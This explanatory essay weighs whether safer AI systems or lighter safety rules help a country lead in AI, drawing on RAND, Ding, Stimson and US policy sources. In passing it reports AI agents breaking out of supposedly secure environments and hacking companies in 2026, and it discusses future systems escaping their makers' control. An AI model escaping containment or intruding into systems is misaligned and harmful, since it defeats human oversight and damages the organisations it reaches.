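# Does a country's AI competitiveness depend on the safety of its systems?

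## What the claim says and where it came from

Countries compete to build, use and sell artificial intelligence, and politicians have called that competition a race since at least 2017. People disagree about how far the safety of a country's systems decides its place in the race. Klaassen and McDonald (2026) claim in the subtitle of *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, an essay for the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, that success will "not be determined by speed, but through public trust and safety". US Vice President JD Vance had already denied this at a summit in Paris in February 2025. He said that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that power plants and chip factories would win it, according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025).

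Supporters of the claim often add that a country will be stronger if it adopts human-complementary policy, which steers AI towards making workers' skills more valuable instead of replacing workers. A commentary in the Washington Examiner says the country with the best-prepared workers will win the race, rather than the one with the most powerful model or the largest data center. Vance does not dispute this, and promised a "pro-worker growth path" in the same speech. *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025) reports that he also granted that not all safety concerns "go out the window".

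Some writers object to the whole framing. The policy researcher Miles Brundage, in a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, argues that fierce rivalry pushes companies and countries to cut corners on safety, which is bad for everyone, whoever is ahead. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, deny that the contest with China is a race, or one worth running.

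### Safe systems, safety rules and public trust

Much of the disagreement comes from using the word "safety" for three different things. AI safety is the degree to which an AI system avoids causing serious harm through error, misuse or loss of human control. Safety regulation consists of legal duties meant to make systems safer, such as testing, reporting, audits or licences, which may or may not succeed. Public trust is the confidence people have in AI, which pollsters measure by asking them. Kowatek's *In Paris, JD Vance skewers EU AI rules, lauds US tech supremacy* quotes a European official at the Paris summit who combined all three, saying that AI "needs the confidence of the people and has to be safe" and that this was the purpose of the AI Act, the European Union's main AI law.

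In practice, the public can trust AI without much published evidence that it is safe. Klaassen and McDonald cite a 2025 survey by the public relations firm Edelman in which 72% of people in China said they trusted AI, compared with 32% in the United States and other Western democracies. Thorbecke's (2026) column on China's AI industry, *The AI arms race has a new front*, cites an analysis of 857 model releases between 2021 and September 2026 in which only 3.6% came with a safety report from the developer. A missing report does not make a model dangerous, but developers published so little safety evidence that the Chinese public can hardly have based its trust on it.

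Chinese companies have also done safety work before the law required it. In the autumn of 2026, Thorbecke reports, Tencent issued an 81-page system card (a document on a model's abilities, tests and risks) that included outside evaluations, a first for a major Chinese AI company. DeepSeek paid outside evaluators to test whether its V4 Pro model could escape human control, and Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of its newest model. Zhipu ran security reviews before releasing GLM 5.3 in stages as an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run). By then, Chinese officials had announced only plans for a law covering the full life cycle of AI. These examples show that a country can get safety work without a general AI law, but they don't prove that the resulting systems are safe.

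Conversely, Europe has regulation but lacks trust by Klaassen and McDonald's figures, since the 32% covers Western democracies generally. Trust may vary widely between those countries, though, and a law can take years to change opinion, if it ever does.

These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. A survey finding that people who trust AI use it more does not show that safer systems would get more use, because people may trust unsafe systems or distrust safe ones. Likewise, complying with a particular law might cost much more than reaching the same level of safety another way, so an estimate of compliance costs is not an estimate of what safety costs. The two opening quotations could both be right, because they address somewhat different concerns. Most of Vance's warnings in Paris were about "excessive regulation", while Klaassen and McDonald mainly worried that the public will not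 use AI it distrusts.

### Five contests

"Leading in AI" is just as hard to define. Jackson (2026) identifies five contests in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for the research organisation RAND. The list draws on the RAND analyst Joel Predd and on Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of RAND. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre's summary of their 2025 Foreign Affairs article *The Real AI Race*, also gives a view of who was ahead in each contest.

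1. Reaching advanced AI first. The prize is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could outthink the smartest humans. For now the visible score is who has the best frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Kahl and Mitre gave the United States a narrow lead, with the top Chinese models only months behind.
2. Adoption in the economy. Economists call this diffusion: the spread of a technology into everyday use across firms, public services and households. American companies excelled in software, but China led the world in installing industrial robots.
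3. Dominance of the global AI market, including the chips, data centers and technical standards on which other countries build. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, put the mark for victory at 80% of the world using American technology. China was courting developing countries that American investors had neglected, with subsidised and "good enough" systems.
4. Military and intelligence use. Kahl and Mitre saw a structural advantage for China, where the state requires civilian and military technology to mix. American security agencies bought slowly and lacked early access to the newest models.
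5. Avoiding a large-scale disaster, which both sides make more likely if they skimp on safety to keep up with each other.

No country wins the last item alone, and it measures safety itself, so counting it as part of "leading" makes the claim true by definition. AI competitiveness is therefore better limited to the other four: a country's standing relative to others in building AI, using it across its economy, selling it abroad and turning it into military power.

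A lead in one of these does not necessarily carry over to the next. US companies plan to spend far more on computing power than their Chinese competitors. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft were then planning to spend in one. But computing power alone doesn't decide the competition, and Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and getting AI into use. In RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* (2025), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues for treating the race as a marathon to get AI widely adopted rather than a sprint to AGI. Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* similarly argues that the country that gains a lasting economic and military advantage will not necessarily be the one that develops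 the technology first.

Jackson adds the costs of AI to the argument, and the rest of it depends on two terms. A head start is how much earlier one country begins to gain from a technology than another. Net benefit is what a country gains from AI after subtracting the cost of accidents, misuse and disruption. A country with a head start can still fall behind in net benefit if its costs stay high enough for long enough.

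It makes little sense to ask whether safety makes a country "lead" without saying in what, because safety could easily help in one kind of competition and hurt in another. For example, three extra months of testing matter a good deal to a developer whose rival is four months behind, but much less to a hospital that will use the system for ten years.

### How strong a claim?

People who say that safety and leadership go together may mean any of three things, and each needs different evidence.

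The weakest version is that safety is compatible with leading. The blogger Scott Alexander argues for it in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, where he estimates that the United States has ten times China's computing power and converts this into a lead of one to two years. Someone who holds this view can accept the safety-performance trade-off, the assumption that time or effort spent on safety reduces capability or speed. They need only show that the lead is longer than the delay safety work adds, not counting any delay the rival also bears. Neither the lead nor the delay is settled. Kahl and Mitre put the lead at "months", which leaves far less room for delay. It also matters whether the delay recurs. A country that is twelve months ahead can absorb a single delay of two months, but if it loses two months every year, its lead is gone in six years.

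A stronger version, roughly Jackson's position, is that safety helps a country lead. For that to be true, safety has to bring in more than it costs, whether through wider adoption, foreign sales, better weapons or fewer expensive accidents. The ideal test would compare countries with similar chips, talent and money but different levels of safety. Too few countries are near the frontier for that, so most of the available evidence has to come from individual companies and from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If the gain is supposed to come from customers, they also need assurance, meaning evidence from tests, audits or certification that a system behaves as its maker says, because they can reward only the safety they can see.

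The strongest version of the claim is that no country can lead in AI without safety. Klaassen and McDonald call reasonable safeguards and public reassurance "preconditions" for technological progress, and expect deployment to stall without them. One clear counterexample would refute this claim, and their own essay contains a possible one. They think China may be years ahead in deployment, with far weaker protections for privacy and civil liberties. They answer that China's political system lets it adopt AI on terms that democracies would reject. That may well be true, but it limits the claim to democracies, and arguably makes it more about trust than safety.

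Thorbecke reaches the strong version differently, by arguing that success must mean systems that stay under control. If "winning" already includes control, no evidence could count against the claim, so it is no longer a prediction. A version that does make a prediction is that a country might gain nothing from being the first to build a future system that was likely to escape its makers or cause damage on a national scale. Supporting that would take evidence about how dangerous such systems are and how far the damage would reach, rather than surveys of public trust.

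Governments have not built their official strategies on either of the stronger versions. Jackson examined the main American, Chinese and European documents and found that all of them deal with AI risk, but none treats the ability to manage it as a general source of national advantage. The US AI Action Plan of 2025 ties advantage to fast development and deployment. A partial exception is its aim of putting the government at the forefront of testing frontier models for national security risks. China's latest five-year plan and its "AI+" initiative include systems for monitoring risk, but present them as precautions. The European approach puts safety near its center but gives little attention to relative advantage.

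Even if the leading countries turned out to have the safest systems, the lead might have come first. A country far ahead can spend months on testing, while one that is behind may feel that it cannot. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, reasons this way. The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026) reports his view that the United States can slow down only as far as China will not catch up. President Trump has gone further and said that winning would itself help with the risks, according to Superville and Tang's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). In both accounts, safety follows from the lead. Wealth could also produce both the lead and the safety, since a rich country can hire capability researchers and safety researchers alike. To separate these explanations, one would look at timing, or at cases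 where safety changed for an outside reason, such as a new law or an accident, and check whether the country's position then moved.

### From 2017 to the autumn of 2026

Talk of an AI race is older than the safety claim. In 2017 Vladimir Putin said that the nation leading in AI would "become the ruler of the world", and China set itself the goal of global leadership by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that by 2018 Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was warning the US Senate that restrictions on American innovation would let Chinese companies get ahead. Paul Scharre's *Killer Apps* (2019), in Foreign Affairs, was an early statement of the opposite worry, that belief in a race would make every country rush out unsafe systems. Safety was prominent at the Bletchley summit in Britain in 2023 and at the meeting in South Korea that followed. The Paris summit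 in February 2025 turned away from that agenda, a change Richards welcomed in a piece for the US Chamber of Commerce. Trump had by then rescinded Biden's order on safety reporting, and the Associated Press (2025) reported that the United States did not join more than 60 nations in signing the summit statement. The administration published its action plan, "Winning the Race", that July, and Klaassen and McDonald replied the next January. The argument became urgent in September 2026. Hyams (2026), in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, describes AI agents breaking out of supposedly secure environments and hacking into companies, and an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigning with a public warning. On September 12 Amodei called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed. Trump answered the next day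 that "whoever wins AI wins". Later that autumn, after meeting Xi Jinping at a summit in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that the two had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details.

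## The case that safer systems put a country ahead

There are two main explanations of how safety might bring a country more than it costs. Klaassen and McDonald think that safe systems earn public trust, which lets AI spread through the economy. Jackson thinks that accidents reduce a country's gains from AI, so a country with fewer or less costly accidents keeps more of them. Either explanation could be right without the other, since accidents could reduce the gains even if the public had no opinion of AI, and accidents that cost very little could still slow AI's spread by frightening people.

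### From safety to trust to deployment

Klaassen and McDonald begin by arguing that a country gains more power from putting good models to work in factories, transport and public services than from having slightly better models. They make an exception for certain military systems, where a few milliseconds could be decisive. In manufacturing, logistics, health care and finance, they expect even models slightly behind the frontier to raise productivity substantially if firms use them widely.

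Most of their examples are Chinese. They report that China uses more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and has 18 fully automated port terminals, with 27 more under construction. DeepSeek has expanded to 260 hospitals. In the United States and Europe, only 40% of firms have built AI into their work, and often only superficially.

A company can train a frontier model without public consent, but wide deployment depends on millions of workers, patients and customers, who can refuse to use a system, work around it or sue. Klaassen and McDonald expect people who doubt that AI is safe or fair to do just that, and nervous institutions to hold back too. So they describe safety as the tracks on which innovation runs. They want outside experts to evaluate AI systems and "red teams" to attack them before release to find failures. They also want citizens to have a say in how AI is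 used, and substantial investment to soften the disruption to jobs. They admit that this may look slower at first.

The link from safety to trust is the weakest part of the argument, because Klaassen and McDonald's explanation of Chinese trust has little to do with safety. They attribute it to an "experiential prior", an expectation formed from earlier technologies. Within about two decades, digital technology visibly improved payments, transport and health care for hundreds of millions of Chinese people, during a longer period of growth that lifted roughly 800 million out of extreme poverty. Klaassen and McDonald trace Western distrust to stagnant wages, offshoring, gig work and online gambling, none of which better testing of AI systems would fix. If this history is right, a government that wants trust should worry at least as much about who gains from AI as about how often it fails. Safety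 might still matter for keeping trust, since a bad accident can frighten people even if audit reports don't reassure them.

Trust in an AI system also doesn't ensure that deploying it will be useful. Klaassen and McDonald cite an MIT report in which 95% of American AI deployments had no measurable effect on profit or loss. Those firms had already adopted the technology, so reluctance to adopt it can't be the whole problem. Klaassen and McDonald suggest that office work, where Western firms mostly use AI, is harder to automate than factory work. Trust may affect whether a hospital buys a system, but the hospital also needs people who can reorganise work around the system.

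### Jeffrey Ding on the spread of technology

The idea that deployment matters more than invention owes much to Jeffrey Ding's book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), which Klaassen and McDonald cite. Ding asks why some countries overtook others during past industrial revolutions. His answer centers on general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have so many uses that they change most of the economy. He argues that the country that spreads such a technology most widely gains the most, even if the inventors live elsewhere. That spread depends on "skill infrastructure", the education and training that produces large numbers of competent engineers as well as a few brilliant ones. The more usual explanation is that the rising country dominated a "leading sector", a new and fast-growing industry such as textiles or chemicals.

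*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a set of reviews with a reply by Ding, covers the main cases. In the late nineteenth century, Germany had the top chemists and a dominant chemical industry, so the leading-sector theory would predict German economic leadership, but the United States took the lead. Ding attributes this to American manufacturers adopting machine tools and interchangeable parts in one industry after another, and applying basic chemical processes more widely. Schneider and Mittelsteadt, who drew on Ding's work in a 2023 essay for the magazine Noema, add that the United States trained more chemical engineers than Germany, which let it use European discoveries.

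*The Origins of American Industrial Success, 1879-1940* (Wright, 1990), an economic historian's study of the same period, points to a different cause. It matched trade statistics with production data for about a hundred industries in most of six sample years to find which inputs American exports used most heavily. The most distinctive was non-renewable natural resources, which exports came to depend on more between 1880 and 1920. The United States led the world in producing coal, copper, petroleum and iron ore, among other minerals, but its overall efficiency in iron and steel around 1908 was only level with Germany's.

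Wright also warns against treating high productivity as proof of technological leadership. Australia, not the United States, had the highest output per hour worked before the First World War. Angus Maddison, the economist who compiled those figures, set Australia aside as a special case because of its natural resources. Wright asks whether the United States was also a special case.

This objection weakens Ding's case without refuting it. Wright found that America's mineral wealth came less from lucky geology than from Americans exploiting their deposits more fully than other countries did, which took advanced technology. A large supply of ordinary mining engineers would fit Ding's theory well. Exports were also a small share of American output, so Wright's evidence is narrower than Ding's claim about the productivity of a whole economy. Still, cheap ore and widespread engineering skill arrived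 together, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the American lead.

Ding's Japanese case has a similar difficulty. Japan dominated consumer electronics in the 1980s but never overtook the United States, and Ding argues that this was because computers spread further through the American economy. David Kang, one of the reviewers, thinks Japan had too few people. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, because its output per person peaked at about 85% of the American level and its total output at 71%. The two explanations could both be partly right, and it is hard to separate such causes with only three industrial revolutions to study, although Ding also compares computerisation statistically across a larger group of countries.

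Even if Ding is right about the past, the theory is hard to use. The political scientist Daniel Drezner complains in the same set of reviews that nobody can reliably identify a general-purpose technology in advance. The gains may also take decades, and few governments plan that far ahead. Schneider and Mittelsteadt quote a passage in which Ding says the key inventions in electricity took more than fifty years to have a large effect on factory productivity, because factories needed new layouts and workers needed new skills.

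The historian Victor Seow asks who decides what counts as successful uptake, since systems that look coherent from a distance are often patchy in practice and officials tend to overstate them. This is a good reason to be cautious about the Chinese examples above, because we can learn little from the number of hospitals with DeepSeek about how many doctors rely on it, or for what. Seow adds that power depends on maintaining a technology as well as spreading it, which ties safety more closely to the theory than Ding does. A widespread technology that often breaks down adds less to a country's strength than one would expect from the number of installations.

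Ding's own theory gives the main role to skills and no comparable role to public trust. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, told a US Senate committee that China was "far from being a science and technology superpower" when judged by its capacity to spread technology. The book likewise finds the United States better placed to train the people AI requires. Klaassen and McDonald adopt the premise but think China may be years ahead. They disagree with Ding partly because they look at robots, ports and hospitals, while Ding looks at software engineers and businesses' use of software. But if the United States is better at spreading AI even though its public trusts AI far less than China's does, low trust can't be the main obstacle to spreading it.

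The premise doesn't lead to any particular policy on safety either. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also says that the biggest long-term benefits will go to countries that get inventions into wide use (CNAS 2025). Schneider and Mittelsteadt agree, and conclude that regulators should begin with a light touch. They oppose licences for AI because, they argue, licensing tends to raise prices and shrink the supply of skilled labour, with little evidence that it improves safety. Yet they want the government to invest in safety research and transparency, because a frightened public might otherwise demand much more harmful rules. This argument for safety is more modest than Klaassen and McDonald's, since it would justify only as much safety spending as the risk of a public backlash warrants.

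### Counting the accidents

Jackson borrows the image of AI competition as a marathon from Ding's RAND paper, and adds that a country's benefits and costs from advanced AI both build up over years. For Jackson, the winner is the country with the largest accumulated net benefit, and reaching advanced AI first does not by itself secure that.

Jackson expects the costs to last, based on the sociologist Charles Perrow's argument about "normal accidents". In a complex system, parts fail in combinations that no designer foresaw. If the system is also tightly coupled (it runs fast and leaves little slack), one failure sets off others before anyone understands what is happening. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices. AI agents, which take actions on their own, would make these systems more complex and faster. In a 2026 survey by the consulting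 firm Deloitte, which Jackson cites, only one in five companies already using AI had a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

Jackson describes four possible worlds to show how much the harm from AI could matter. None includes human extinction or unlimited abundance. AI brings large benefits in all four, and only the harm varies.

1. In the mildest, accidents are like occasional small fires. Most are cheap and affect a single firm, so AI yields a large net benefit.
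2. Next come bigger or more frequent fires, with lasting disruption and some unrest over lost jobs. The benefits still exceed the costs, but only modestly.
3. In a world of wildfires, damage spreads across whole industries and countries. AI costs slightly more than it brings in.
4. In a firestorm, the costs are close to catastrophic and far exceed the benefits. Countries suffer again and again from accidents that others caused.

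Jackson then compares a leader with a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5% lower accident costs. The runner-up eventually pulls ahead in both middle worlds, but its advantage looks trivial. Jackson's charts have no units, so illustrative numbers help show why.

Suppose that AI is worth 100 a year to each country before accidents, and that the runner-up starts two years late. (None of these numbers is Jackson's.) If the leader's accidents cost 90 a year, the runner-up's cost 85.5, so the leader keeps 10 a year and the runner-up keeps 14.5. After *t* years the leader has gained 10*t* and the runner-up 14.5 × (*t* − 2). These are equal when *t* is about 6.4, so the runner-up passes the leader less than four and a half years after its own start.

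The small difference in losses has a large effect because accidents wipe out nearly all of the leader's benefit. Avoiding 4.5 in losses saves only 4.5% of the total benefit of 100 but raises the net gain of 10 by 45%. The same percentage reduction in losses has much less effect when accident losses are small, as the table shows.

| World | Leader's accident costs per year | Leader's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | When the runner-up passes the leader |
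|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small fires | 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| Bigger fires | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After 6.4 years |
| Wildfires | 104 | −4 | 1.2 | Ahead from the outset |
| Firestorm | 200 | −100 | −90 | Ahead from the outset |

In the mildest world, the runner-up needs 162 years to get ahead, which in practice means never. In the two worst, it is ahead before it has used AI at all, because the leader has been losing money rather than because of lower accident costs. In the firestorm, a country that never adopted AI would do better than either of them, provided that other countries' accidents did not affect it.

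Jackson expects that they would not, and points out that a runner-up hit by the leader's accidents while it waits starts with losses to make up. If it loses 9 a year to those accidents for the two years before it starts, it passes the leader in the world of bigger fires after 10.4 years instead of 6.4. Development costs shorten that time, because the leader has to recover what it spent on getting there first, while a country that never joined the race does not. American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

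The runner-up also has to keep its advantage long enough to catch up. Suppose the leader copies the runner-up's methods after four years and brings its accident costs down to 85.5. By then the leader has gained 40 and the runner-up 29. Both then gain 14.5 a year, so the runner-up stays 11 behind. Methods for avoiding accidents may be easy to copy, particularly if companies publish them or sell the same products in both countries.

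### If the gains grow

For simplicity, Jackson keeps each country's costs the same from year to year, and the example above also keeps the benefits constant. But few people expect the benefits of AI to stay flat, and if they grow, the country that starts first has an advantage.

Suppose each country's net benefit grows by the same percentage every year from its own start. The leader, which started two years earlier, then always has two more years of growth than the runner-up. If the yearly growth rate is *g* and the delay is *D* years, this head start multiplies the leader's net benefit by (1 + *g*)^*D*. The runner-up can overtake only if its safety advantage makes its starting net benefit more than (1 + *g*)^*D* times the leader's. In the world of bigger fires, its starting net benefit is 1.45 times the leader's (14.5 versus 10).

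| Yearly growth of net benefit | Ratio needed with a two-year delay | When the runner-up passes the leader |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | After 6.4 years |
| 10% | 1.21 | After 8.6 years |
| 15% | 1.32 | After 11 years |
| 20% | 1.44 | After 23 years |
| 25% | 1.56 | Never |

The leader eventually loses its lead unless the growth rate exceeds about 20%. That threshold is much lower if accidents cost little. With accident costs of 20 and 19, the ratio is barely above 1, and growth of even 0.7% a year keeps the leader ahead permanently.

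The same formula also gives the longest a country can delay to make its systems safer and still come out ahead in the end. Suppose the safer systems would raise its starting net benefit by 45%. If AI's benefits grow 10% a year, the country could start up to 3.9 years late. At 25% growth, the limit is only about 20 months. So people who agree on how much harm accidents would do can still disagree about whether to wait, because they expect AI's benefits to grow at different rates.

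The outcome depends heavily on where the growth comes from. The table assumes that each country has to go through the same stages itself, as its firms gain experience and reorganise. If the technology instead improves for everyone at once, a latecomer can start with the mature version. The runner-up then misses only the first two years of benefits and passes the leader after about 4.6 years, even at 25% growth. Jackson mentions similar advantages for late adopters, who can learn from the leader's mistakes and buy products that others have already improved.

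The two arguments for safety fit together less well than their shared image of a marathon suggests. A country can import a mature model quickly, but it can't import trained workers and reorganised factories in the same way, and Ding thinks that training and reorganising account for much of the delay in benefiting from a new technology. If Ding's history is right, a good part of the growth should come from a country's own experience, so Jackson's runner-up would find it harder to recover from a late start.

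Jackson's argument works best when accidents cancel out a large share of the benefits and the safer country is only slightly behind. It also requires that the country stay safer for years and that gains either grow slowly or spread quickly across borders. An early leader must not be able to use its position to shut others out, which depends on how long leads last. Jackson explicitly excludes futures in which the first country gets a massive and permanent advantage.

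The case depends most on what fraction of AI's benefits accidents consume, which nobody has measured. Jackson judged in July 2026 that the costs of incidents so far were relatively modest and fell mostly on whoever caused them. That resembles the world of small fires, where a 5% advantage is worth almost nothing. The agent break-outs that became public two months later may point to something worse, but a few alarming incidents do not show that accidents consume anything close to 90% of AI's benefits. The case for safety as a source of national advantage therefore rests mostly on the possibility that accidents will do much more damage in the future. Jackson calls it a hedge, and a hedge can be worthwhile even if the bad outcome is unlikely.

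Jackson's proposals also differ somewhat from making frontier models safer. Jackson wants firms to limit what agents can access and how fast they can act, and wants power companies and emergency services to keep ways of working without AI. Limits on an agent make the deployed system safer, while manual backups reduce the harm from its failures without making the system itself any safer. Two countries could run the same model and suffer very different amounts of harm from accidents, so Jackson's argument supports careful use more directly than it supports longer testing before release. The argument is also easier to accept for someone who worries about speed, because many of the measures don't involve how companies design and build AI and would not delay new models.

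### Brakes, accelerators and the White House

Chinese officials have expressed a similar idea by comparing AI development to driving. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that without control of the brakes "we can't confidently press the accelerator", as translated in *Chinese vice premier calls for responsible AI global governance* (Cao, 2025), an article in the state-run China Daily. *Ding Xuexiang on Enabling AI and Other Scientific and Technological Innovation* (Chinese Consulate General in Mumbai, 2025) has a slightly different wording, in which the driver holds back because they are unsure the brake works. That version is about assurance. Working brakes make a driver go faster only if the driver knows they work and was worried about crashing.

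The comparison is part of a wider Chinese doctrine of balancing development and security. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so the doctrine covers political control as well as accidents. A country could greatly improve security in this sense, for example by making chatbots avoid forbidden subjects, without making its AI less likely to cause serious harm.

China's 2023 rules for generative AI give some idea of how the balance works in practice. Schneider and Mittelsteadt recount that the first draft required all training data and outputs to be "true and accurate". Companies and academics objected that this was unrealistic. The final rules asked only for effective measures to improve accuracy, and they exempted companies' internal research. Regulators thus loosened the rules when they threatened to halt development. That is consistent with balancing two aims, but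 it gives little sign that Beijing thinks stricter rules would speed up development.

The vice premier did not present safety as a way to beat the United States either. By the consulate's account, he said that China would not engage in "excessive international competition", warned that a disorderly contest would become a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore, and called for rules under the United Nations. Governments often describe their own intentions generously, and China does compete hard in AI. But the vice premier's version of the brakes argument is about developing with confidence, and it would apply just as well to a country with no rivals.

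American executives made the link to trust more directly at the White House on September 29, 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, quotes Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was sitting beside President Trump, as saying, "Trust and innovation are not in conflict. Safety is how trust is earned." Mark Zuckerberg of Meta spoke of the need to build public confidence that AI works as intended, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. Both executives made Klaassen and McDonald's argument in almost the same words, and their companies profit when AI spreads.

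The remarks are therefore useful evidence of what the industry thinks its customers want, but not of whether safety earns their trust. The companies also had an immediate reason to reassure people, after what Basu calls the most alarming run of AI safety failures yet. Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI had come to sign a one-page accord that Trump called "morally binding". The accord provides for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight. It leaves the companies to police themselves and refers only vaguely to future laws. Trump's adviser David Sacks treated the accord as a success for the president's leadership, while Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who signed it, told reporters that it was only "a start".

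## The case that safety rules put a country behind

The administration that hosted the September signing had spent most of the previous twenty months arguing that safety regulation threatened American leadership. Broadly, the argument is that whoever leads in AI will gain great economic and military power, that China is only months behind, and that regulation delays developers by months. A country that restricts its own developers would then lose its lead to a rival that may care less about safety.

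### From Paris to "whoever wins AI wins"

At the Paris summit in February 2025, Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he warned that restricting AI now would mean "paralyzing one of the most promising technologies we have seen in generations" and would unfairly benefit today's leading companies. He attributed the American lead to an "open regulatory environment" in which people could experiment and invest. He expected the United States to receive more than half of the roughly $700 billion the world would spend on AI in 2028.

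R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda* praised Vance's speech as a defence of "permissionless innovation", the idea that people should be free to try a new technology without first getting approval. R Street, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, thinks that if heavy regulation weakens Western technology companies, autocratic governments will fill the gap with systems that do less to protect free speech and privacy.

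The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* followed the speech that July with instructions for federal agencies to find and repeal rules that unnecessarily hinder AI. It also called for a review of the Federal Trade Commission's investigations from the Biden years for theories of liability that burden innovation. Agencies that award AI-related funding were to consider how heavily each state regulates AI, though states could still pass "prudent laws". TIME reported that Trump used the launch to make it American policy "to do whatever it takes to lead the world in artificial intelligence". The Pentagon took a similar view of military AI in a memo the following January.

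The administration and its allies also tried to override state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) recounts that the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation in May 2025, after supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban did not become law. In March 2026 the White House tried again with a framework that asked Congress to override burdensome state AI laws, bar states from regulating AI development, and avoid creating a new federal regulator (White House, 2026). States would keep their general laws against fraud and their protections for consumers and children. The White House argued that a patchwork of state rules "would hinder our national competitiveness". That is a good argument for a single national standard, but such a standard could be strict or lax, and the White House wanted a "minimally burdensome"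 one.

David Sacks warned that overregulation could make the United States lose its lead of six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026). When the heads of the AI companies called for a slowdown that September, Sacks replied that they could simply agree not to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic".

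When a reporter asked Trump that same weekend whether the industry should slow down or be regulated, he answered that "whoever wins AI wins". He said the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to keep it that way. Superville and Tang report that he accepted the need for some regulation without giving details, and blamed the warnings on "negative forces" who were raising "things that won't happen". Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, also wanted "some guardrails", but said losing the edge over China would threaten national security.

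Some Europeans make much the same complaint about their own rules. Mario Draghi, the former president of the European Central Bank, argued in his 2024 report *The Future of European Competitiveness* that the European Union's approach to technology companies hampers innovation. He counted around 100 laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. A year later he called for a pause in the AI Act's rules on high-risk uses, such as health care and critical infrastructure, until their drawbacks were better understood. But he also blamed Europe's weak position on a fragmented market and a shortage of capital for growing companies, so his report doesn't show that regulation alone put Europe behind.

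### How rules could slow a country

Safety rules slow developers most directly by making them wait for approval. If a regulator has to clear a model before release, rivals can catch up in the meantime, and in a fast-moving field the model may be out of date when it appears. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University who rejects the case against regulation, notes that Baidu held back its chatbot, ERNIE Bot, for roughly six months while regulators completed the security assessment that China's 2023 rules required. Abiri rightly cites this as evidence that Chinese companies are regulated too, but the delay was also about as long as the entire American lead, at the low end of Sacks's estimate. The developer loses sales and feedback while it waits, though its research need not slow, because it can keep working on its next model.

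Compliance costs take a larger share of a small firm's budget, because much of the work is the same whatever the size of the company. A law that costs $2 million a year to comply with would take 10% of the budget of a start-up that spends $20 million a year, but only 0.01% for a company that spends $20 billion. Vance made this point in Paris about the GDPR, Europe's data protection law, and said that some small firms had found it easier to block European users.

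Legislators can exempt small developers, but they have to decide who counts as small. In November 2026 Sacks objected to proposed safety rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, or basic arithmetic operations. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models use about a hundred times as much, so the rules would reach well below the frontier and help the richest laboratories. A higher threshold would largely meet this objection. Avoiding legislation doesn't necessarily protect small companies either. In August 2026 the government settled on a voluntary framework for frontier models after meeting the leading companies, and Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports that smaller laboratories were unhappy about not being kept informed.

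Talent and capital may also move abroad. OpenAI warned the US government in 2025 about "regulatory arbitrage", in which development shifts to wherever oversight is lightest. People who share this worry often cite Draghi's figures. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that grew to be worth more than $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. But those companies were founded, and many of them left, before the EU had an AI law, so the figures are stronger evidence that companies can move than that AI safety rules cause them to.

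Fourth, safety rules that limit the use of AI also limit what people learn from using it. Developers discover failures that no test had revealed, and firms work out which tasks the systems are good for. The White House plan therefore called for a "try-first" culture, with "regulatory sandboxes" in which companies could quickly test AI tools while sharing their data and results. This argument fits Jeffrey Ding's account of how countries gain from technology, since much of the skill he considers decisive comes from practice. People also learn about safety by using AI. However, a trial in ten hospitals should reveal most of the common errors that a release to a thousand would, and do far less damage, so the argument supports early use on a small scale more than unrestricted release.

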